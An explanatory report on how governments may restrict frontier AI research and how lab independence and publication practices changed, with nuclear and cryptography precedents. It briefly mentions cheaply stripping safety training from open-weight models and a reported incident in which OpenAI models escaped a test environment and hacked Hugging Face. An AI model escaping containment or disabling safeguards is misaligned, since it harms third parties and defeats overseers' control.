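# State restriction of frontier AI publication and the independence of AI labs from governments

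## What can be restricted and what independence from government means

Governments sometimes forbid people to publish technical knowledge, and sometimes direct the organisations that produce it. The United States restricted nuclear physics and cryptography in the twentieth century, and in 2026 it applied similar powers to artificial intelligence. Most of the knowledge now at issue belongs to a few private companies called frontier labs, which train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and xAI. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary.

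Whether states will stop companies and universities from sharing advanced AI results is a separate question from whether a company that produces such results can stay free of state direction. State direction here means a government deciding what the company researches, releases or sells, and to whom. The two questions can have different answers. A government might forbid a lab to publish one finding but otherwise leave it alone, or it might steer a lab through purchase contracts while the lab's researchers publish whatever they like.

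### Five things a state might restrict

How well a state can restrict AI research depends on what it wants to hold back. The oldest case is a paper or the method it describes. Only the authors and their employer have it until publication, when it becomes available to every reader. Anyone who understands it can then copy it without equipment. A journal can retract an article, but that only marks it as unreliable, and readers still know what it said. Even an unpublished method can spread, because researchers who change jobs remember it.

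Computer code is both a description people can learn from and a tool machines can run. Programmers and their employers hold it, and anyone with the file can make a perfect copy in seconds. Deleting code from a website doesn't remove the copies other people have. The US government once treated some code as a weapon. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that in the 1990s, US rules required a Berkeley student named Daniel Bernstein to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before putting an encryption program online.

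A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine most of what it can do. The developer trains the model by adjusting these numbers repeatedly over huge amounts of data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as setting how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking anyone. The lab ends up with the weights as a file, although developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

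Some developers publish that file, so that anyone may download the model's weights. Examples of these open-weight models include Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, and Meta does not publish Llama's training code. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that, unlike nuclear capability, copies can spread worldwide within hours. Hosting sites can remove their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but copies on private disks remain. Theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same problem, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The main limit on misuse is practical, since the largest models take expertise to run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore attributes the danger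 of their misuse mainly to well-resourced actors.

Most people have only model access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers, through a chat page or an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and receive answers. The developer keeps the weights and can withdraw access at any time, from one customer or from everybody, so access is the easiest of the five to restrict after release. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes one such restriction in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5.

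However, cutting off access does not recover what users have already received. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student acquires much of the teacher's ability without the cost of training from scratch, even if the teacher's weights stay secure. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the exposure comes from APIs that return rich outputs, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

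The last thing that can be restricted is a discovery that researchers make in another field using a model. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about one. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies told the US government. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that they also restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays an unconfirmed account that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research.

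This kind of secrecy protects only the companies' own copies of the finding. Someone might steal one, a risk that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises. A more awkward problem is that a third lab with an equally good model could work out the same mathematics itself, as two labs did separately within months. Once other researchers hear that a weakness exists, they also know roughly where to look, even without being told the method.

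A government that wants to keep papers, code, weights or discoveries from spreading must act before they get out. Lawyers call an order that forbids speech before publication a prior restraint. With access to a model, a government can wait before imposing restrictions and can change its decision later.

### From request to nationalization

Independence from government comes in degrees. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the seizure of a company at the far end of a continuum and identifies the real issue as who has custody of a model, who may release it and who controls access to it. Six steps cover most of that continuum.

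| Step | What the state does | What the lab still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks the lab to delay, limit or drop something, without a formal order | Everything in law, including whether to refuse |
| Contract condition | Buys from the lab on terms that fix how the state may use the model | Whether to sign, and how it deals with other customers |
| Licence | Forbids a release or an export until an official approves it | What it researches, trains and uses internally, but not when or to whom it releases the licensed item |
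| Standing supervision | Keeps auditors, inspectors or reporting duties in the lab's ordinary work | Its aims and products, within limits that outsiders keep checking |
| Shareholding | Acquires part of the company | Nearly everything if the shares bring no say; less if they bring votes or a veto |
| Nationalization | Takes ownership or control of the company | Nothing that the state chooses to decide instead |

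A government does not have to take these steps in order. It can be a lab's customer, licensing authority and shareholder at the same time, and pressure it applies in one role can make a polite suggestion in another hard to refuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to their models in 2026 at the government's request. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at finding software flaws. When Anthropic wanted to let more companies use it, the White House said no, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubted that the White House had any legal say in the matter, but he also thought that testing the point would have been unwise. OpenAI later agreed to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group first, with the government approving customers one by one, according to SAN. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam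 Altman, called this "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. A company that expects a binding order if it declines a request has less freedom than the first row of the table indicates.

Contract conditions leave labs more independence, at least in principle, because both sides can propose them. Anthropic offered the Pentagon its models with two exclusions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected, and according to The Cairo Review, the two sides disagreed over who gets to decide which uses are acceptable.

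Under licensing, a lab needs government approval to release a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the American arrangements of autumn 2026 as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had not published. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put something similar into statute by requiring approval before any advanced model's release. A government can control release without restricting training. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, objected to the GPT-5.6 arrangement for this reason, arguing that labs can keep building and that the gap between what they have internally and what the public can use will widen.

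Where to rank supervision is debatable. A lab that only reports what it is doing gives up very little, and The Cairo Review accordingly puts "visibility" before permission in its account of how American control might escalate. But permanent auditors can see all of a lab's work, while a licensing officer sees one product at a time. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI) gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much independence labs lose as a result will depend on what the auditors may look at and whom they tell.

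The size of a government's shareholding is a poor guide to its influence over a company. Under a 2025 deal, the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In US Steel it holds a "golden share" (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*), which typically lets the holder veto certain major decisions, however small its stake. Altman has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). That percentage alone doesn't show whether the government's stake would resemble the one in Intel or the one in US Steel.

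Nationalization would end a lab's independence as a company, but its researchers could still resign, which matters because the field depends heavily on a small number of skilled people. The Cairo Review lists losing top researchers as one reason a nationalized Chinese lab could fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that he finds it very strange for private companies to be developing advanced AI at all. However, he would not hand his company to the government and prefers joint governance among several governments, according to Xataka's *¿Por qué esto no lo está construyendo el Gobierno?*.

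### The reasons for restriction and for openness

The dispute over whether to use such powers predates the events of 2026 and has centred on open weights. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and act, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, although OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and the model-hosting company Hugging Face favour openness. The dispute also concerns highly capable systems, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

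People who favour restriction usually begin with misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the developer can neither monitor how people use such copies nor recall them. Another concern is that a rival state's army and intelligence services can use any model they manage to download or steal. For this sort of reason, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the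 President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Others worry about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A developer that hosts its own model can repair it or switch it off everywhere at once, but nobody can do this once other people are running copies around the world.

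The case for openness often starts with checking results. Outsiders cannot properly test a claim about a model if the method, code and weights all stay secret, and open weights let many more researchers evaluate a model and look for flaws (though Bengio and colleagues add that this does not guarantee that anyone finds them). Outside scrutiny also supports defence. In cryptography, as Anthropic puts it, systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and a weakness that friendly researchers find early leaves defenders time to act. Openness also aids progress, because few universities and few poorer countries can pay to train a frontier model, but they can adapt an open one to a minority language or to taking medical notes. Finally, openness limits what any one government or company can do alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)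 lists decentralising power among the benefits of open weights, and warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stay closed. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies this worry to the state. He rejects both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and partnerships) because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiment.

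## How AI labs and universities have changed what they publish

AI companies were withholding some of their research years before governments showed much interest in restricting its publication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months while it looked for signs of misuse, and published the weights of the largest in November. OpenAI also withheld the training data and training code, but it had described its method in a paper from the start. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, used that description to rebuild the dataset and train their own copy of the model, which they published in August.

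When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report covered exam scores and safety tests at length but omitted the model's size, architecture (the design of the network), hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons but didn't say how much each had mattered. Outsiders can't tell, because the same omissions serve both purposes.

Google had more to change because its researchers had published so much. In 2017 they described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha quoted by Sifted. Google already vetted some papers through a "sensitive topics" review, introduced around the end of 2020. After the company had ousted two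 prominent researchers and rejected their work, its executives promised staff that most papers would avoid extra checks, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a more commercial kind of vetting at DeepMind. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that new rules made it harder to publish and that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carries an extract of the report, quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting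 out the transformer papers for general use now." Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to staff, DeepMind had also held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

These accounts come from unnamed staff, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has since confirmed the general direction. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he said some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable.

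### What the large American labs disclose now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta tell the public a fair amount about how their models behave and much less about how they built them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

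Most of what the labs do publish concerns testing and policy. A new model usually comes with a system card, which reports how the developer tested it for useful and dangerous abilities. The four companies also publish safety frameworks, which state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous in specified ways. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds that these frameworks are fuller than before but sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies released the new versions as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so they probably published some of this information because governments demanded it.

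Anthropic discloses the most about how its models are meant to behave. It publishes a specification of how Claude should act, and its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives before a user types anything. It also publishes a lot of interpretability research, which studies how calculations inside a model produce its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), for example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyming word before writing the line that will end with it. Rival labs can learn from such papers, but the papers don't explain how to train a stronger model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without its weights.

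OpenAI has started publishing results from its unreleased models. In October 2026 it put 722 mathematics manuscripts from one such model online under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs might contain errors. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a similar case at Anthropic, where an unreleased research version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

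The manuscripts are evidence that labs aren't simply becoming more secretive, because mathematicians can read, check and use them. But a proof doesn't reveal how the model that found it was trained. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to disclosing that in a November 2026 essay, which released figures on the company's progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). He published them to argue for common limits across the industry. Rivals can learn from such figures how far ahead OpenAI is, though not necessarily how it got there.

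Google has been criticised even over routine documents. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety pledges by releasing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google has also moved most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its widely used system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to other work, according to a July 2026 Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Those scientists may still publish, so the reshuffle is weak evidence of secrecy, but it suggests that Google now has priorities other than the open science that made DeepMind famous.

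Meta used to stand apart because anyone could download its flagship models, but its practice is now mixed. Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that Meta had launched an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. By November, Meta was also selling access to a model called Muse Ember by the token (a small unit of text), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

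Labs also try to influence what other people publish about them. Reuters found in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), Anthropic said that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, but leaves the methods and final conclusions to them. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential information but doesn't insist on editing whole texts. One of the reports concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis before it came out, although the researchers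 maintained that the published version kept their main conclusions.

### Counting models, papers and disclosures

Companies now produce far more notable AI models than universities do, although this count is an incomplete measure of how the field divides between them. Stanford HAI took its figures from a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, as it stood on 12 February 2026. The list covers models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. Only four of the 95 were released with open-source training code, while 80 were released without any training code. In 2020 those two groups were about equal.

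The list isn't a census, because people at Epoch choose the entries by hand and keep adding older models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, while the printed report gives 50 and 30. Revisions of that size are too small to reverse the corporate lead. However, a university team that invents a training technique won't appear in the count unless it also trains a notable model with it.

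The pattern for papers is nearly the opposite. In the same report, Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. China produced 17.8% of them, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. Among papers whose authors' institutions are known, academic institutions produced 68.1%, government bodies 12.4% and companies 11.5%. Stanford HAI takes these figures from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and uses software to identify the ones about AI. The country shares are rough because the count includes only publications in English, which presumably understates China's share, and because Stanford HAI could not establish a country for 39% of them.

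A bigger problem is that a count gives every paper the same weight. If Google had kept the transformer design to itself in 2017, the year's total would have fallen by one. The 258,000 total also doesn't show whether the papers include the methods that make the best current models better than last year's. The gaps in the GPT-4 report and DeepMind's rules for "strategic" papers suggest that many of those methods are missing.

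Citations are a slightly better measure of importance. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, the number from companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. A fall would be expected if companies had stopped publishing their best work, but it's far from proof. The count excludes papers that companies wrote jointly with universities, and Google still contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, as many as Stanford University. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so the list may change, and unpublished methods can't appear on it.

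*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering information a developer could make public, such as how much computing the final training run used, which outside parties tested the model for risks, and the five largest government contracts for its use. Companies could submit their own reports and dispute draft scores. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the December 2025 edition. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects.

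The table shows the four large labs. The 2025 scores come from Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*. The 2024 scores are the 2025 scores plus the declines that Wan and colleagues list. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records which models the team examined and who prepared each report.

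| Company | Model examined in 2025 | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | The index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | Meta |

Some of the fall comes from changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the drop would be roughly half as large. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic did not write one in 2025. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024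 but not in 2025.

The index is also a poor guide to whether frontier methods are public. Only three of its 100 indicators deal with training methods, compared with nine for computing and its environmental effects. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, although it isn't at the frontier. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, even though they all released open weights for the models that the team examined.

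### What universities can do with less computing power

Universities publish most of the papers but train almost none of the notable models, mainly because few could pay for a frontier training run. The gap in computing power is also widening. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used to train models, and that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, largely because of the big cloud companies. At that rate, a university cluster that stays the same size has less than a tenth of its former share of world capacity after two years.

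This limits what academics can discover as well as what they can build. Some training techniques help small models but not large ones, or the reverse, and a researcher without a large cluster can't find out which. Outsiders also can't inspect a closed model's internals, and its developer may change the model halfway through a study or withdraw access.

Open-weight models give academics back much of this. A team with a few chips can download one, look at its internal calculations, retrain it for a new language or try to break its safeguards. The Llama 2 experiment showed that such work can be very cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

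Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for the training data. Researchers can therefore study the finished model but not how its data shaped it, and they can't easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. A few public and nonprofit projects do publish this information. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 but got comparable results on several benchmarks because the institute selected and cleaned its data carefully. Both projects show that organizations other than the large companies can still publish a complete method, though not yet for the most capable models.

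### The NeurIPS dispute over sanctioned authors

Researchers from universities and companies have long met at the same conferences, where a single paper might have authors from Stanford, Google and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2026 US sanctions briefly threatened this collaboration at NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences. On 23 March its organisers added a clause to the submission handbook stating that US law required them to reject papers from sanctioned institutions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026). Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the rule was based on the Specially Designated Nationals list, a US government list of people and organisations with which Americans may not do business, and that it affected several Chinese technology companies.

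The reaction in China was quick. On 25 March the China Computer Federation condemned the rule as politicising academic exchange. *When Politics Invades the Lab* (2026) recounts that researchers at Alibaba and Tencent publicly refused to review papers, and that senior Tencent researchers gave up their roles at NeurIPS. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. On 27 March the organisers apologised and changed the rule, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. They said they had gone beyond their legal obligations, which implies that some obligations remain.

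A major conference tried to exclude authors because of where they worked, but the rule lasted four days. The US government doesn't appear to have asked for it. The organisers thought sanctions law required more of them than it did, and institutions that fear penalties may often make the same mistake. The organisers withdrew the rule because they needed Chinese researchers as authors and reviewers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports a similar dependence at the Association for Computing Machinery, where 40% of the 40,000 articles published in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, double the share in 2020. The share of papers that Chinese and American researchers write together has nevertheless been declining for some years, so the two research communities may drift apart even without a formal ban.

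### What corporate secrecy leaves for the state

Labs' reasons for withholding research affect what they withhold and for how long, which partly determines how much this history helps or hinders a government. A commercial secret loses value as rivals catch up. DeepMind's six-month embargo fits a commercial motive, since a paper too dangerous to publish would probably still be dangerous six months later.

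Safety concerns more often lead a lab to restrict the model itself. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved. The model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think that human control is falling dangerously far behind the models' abilities. According to Freedom Bunker, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

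State motives play a part when a law restricts publication, as sanctions law seemed to at NeurIPS, or when an official asks for findings to be withheld, as the NSA reportedly did with the cryptography findings.

Labs have an incentive to describe commercial decisions as safety decisions, and the two are often hard to separate. RBC-Ukraine notes that what companies regard as trade secrets often overlaps with information about their models' risks. A lab's willingness to lose money is a better sign of a safety motive than its own description of a decision. According to Business Today, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security and might hold back releases at a commercial cost, although only Anthropic can say what the delay cost.

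Weights and model access seem easier to restrict when few organisations hold the knowledge. OpenAI and Google produced the most notable models in 2025, with 19 and 12, and US officials can contact both directly. But Alibaba came third with 11, and no American order binds a company in China. Ideas are also harder to contain than files. Albergotti found that people at top labs tend to think secrecy makes little difference, because researchers change employers so often that the work might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees and counts the retreat from open research among the things slowing AI down. Both could be right if departing staff carry ideas mostly to rival labs nearby, while universities and foreign companies wait longer for them. In that case, the small number of holders would help a government keep a method from foreign rivals, but it would have to worry about researchers changing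 employers as well as about publications.

Commercial secrecy covers only some of what a government may want to keep private, because companies protect what is valuable to competitors. The US government would not have to stop DeepMind from publishing a new transformer if DeepMind would refuse to publish it anyway. But OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results because they advertised its model and revealed little about its training. If one of those results had weakened a cipher, commercial caution alone would not have kept it private. A company can also end its secrecy whenever it finds a reason to, as OpenAI did with its pretraining figures. Commercial secrecy hides methods from officials too, and a government can't restrict a method it has never heard of. The government may therefore need to make companies disclose their methods to it before it can stop them from publishing.

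Wide academic publishing makes restriction harder in any area where universities are strong. Researchers around the world publish a quarter of a million papers a year, so an order that binds only American authors would miss most of the literature, and the failure of the NeurIPS rule shows how quickly foreign researchers can make it damaging to exclude them. This public literature includes methods for retraining open-weight models, removing their safeguards and studying their internals, which a government would struggle to withdraw. But the volume of academic work offers much less protection from restriction to a technique that only works on a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Perhaps a dozen companies could discover such a technique, and most of them would rather not publish it.

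## How governments restricted nuclear, cryptographic and biological research

In 1940, nuclear physicists withheld results before a government required it, as AI labs have since done. The US government later replaced this voluntary restraint with the strictest secrecy rule in American law. When officials then tried to restrict cryptography and influenza research, they had much weaker powers and usually managed only to delay publication.

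### Nuclear physics and the born-secret rule

In late 1938, scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a heavy atom splits and releases energy. Physicists in several countries soon saw that fission might set off a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. At the time, university scientists held this knowledge and published their findings freely. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Early in 1939 he began asking colleagues not to publish their chain-reaction results.

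Physicists at first resisted withholding their nuclear research. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in the spring of 1939, and Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published their own measurements. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a congressional study of secrecy powers, many scientists resisted because their work had depended on free exchange for decades. But in April 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers that might help Germany, although no law required them to.

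*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites an episode suggesting that withholding nuclear papers worked. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. They might have found their mistake if they had read the American paper. Some historians are less sure, because German officials seem to have known that very pure graphite could work but to have thought it too expensive.

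The absence of published papers also revealed that the research was secret. Early in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through American and British journals and noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb. By October the Soviet Union had a scientist in charge of a bomb project. Soviet spies were already reporting on British work, so Flyorov's letter was probably not the only cause.

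The US government took over the secrecy in August 1942, when it set up the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Scientists who joined accepted secrecy as a condition of the job and signed over their inventions. Officials also secured supplies of uranium ore. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, barely twenty officials had formal access to information about the whole project. The work stayed secret from Germany and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in August 1949.

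After the war Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent and extended it to people who had never worked for the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to generate energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, so it is called "born secret". Other information usually becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, and the government must have some claim to it. As the government reads the law, a physicist who worked out a bomb design without seeing any official documents would have no right to publish it.

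*The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, tested that reading in 1979 when it planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which forbade publication while the case went on. He thought that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war, whereas the magazine could still publish later if he wrongly stopped it.

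The magazine obeyed the order and appealed. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much the same design in a letter to a senator. The lawsuit had made his work easier, since the government was unlikely to go to court over a design that was wrong. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The injunction lapsed after less than six months, and Morland's article came out in November. Because the appeal court never ruled, the case did not settle whether the born-secret rule can bind private citizens.

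Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research, and suggest that it may have helped keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. That effect is hard to establish, because a group with a complete bomb design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes a large industrial plant, and governments guard the existing stocks. Since 1979 anyone has been able to read roughly how a hydrogen bomb works, yet no such group is known to have built even a simpler nuclear weapon. This suggests that controlling the material has mattered more than controlling the information, at least against groups without state backing.

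### Cryptography from 1977 to the end of voluntary review

Cryptographers need no rare material. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the serious cryptographers in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered both the idea and the method a few years earlier. They kept their work secret until 1997, by which time millions of people were using the academics' version.

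In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that it and the researchers due to present new encryption methods at a symposium might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The institute went ahead with the symposium. Some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities would legally back the speakers, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

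The threat was credible, though. US export rules covered technical data about cryptography as well as equipment. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had used such rules to restrict papers at open scientific meetings inside the United States, on the grounds that foreigners might hear them.

The government used a different power on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university had applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order, under which he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The office didn't tell him the reason for the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal. Inventors in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice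 scrambler they wanted to sell. Davida and the Seattle inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew his order in June 1978 and theirs in October.

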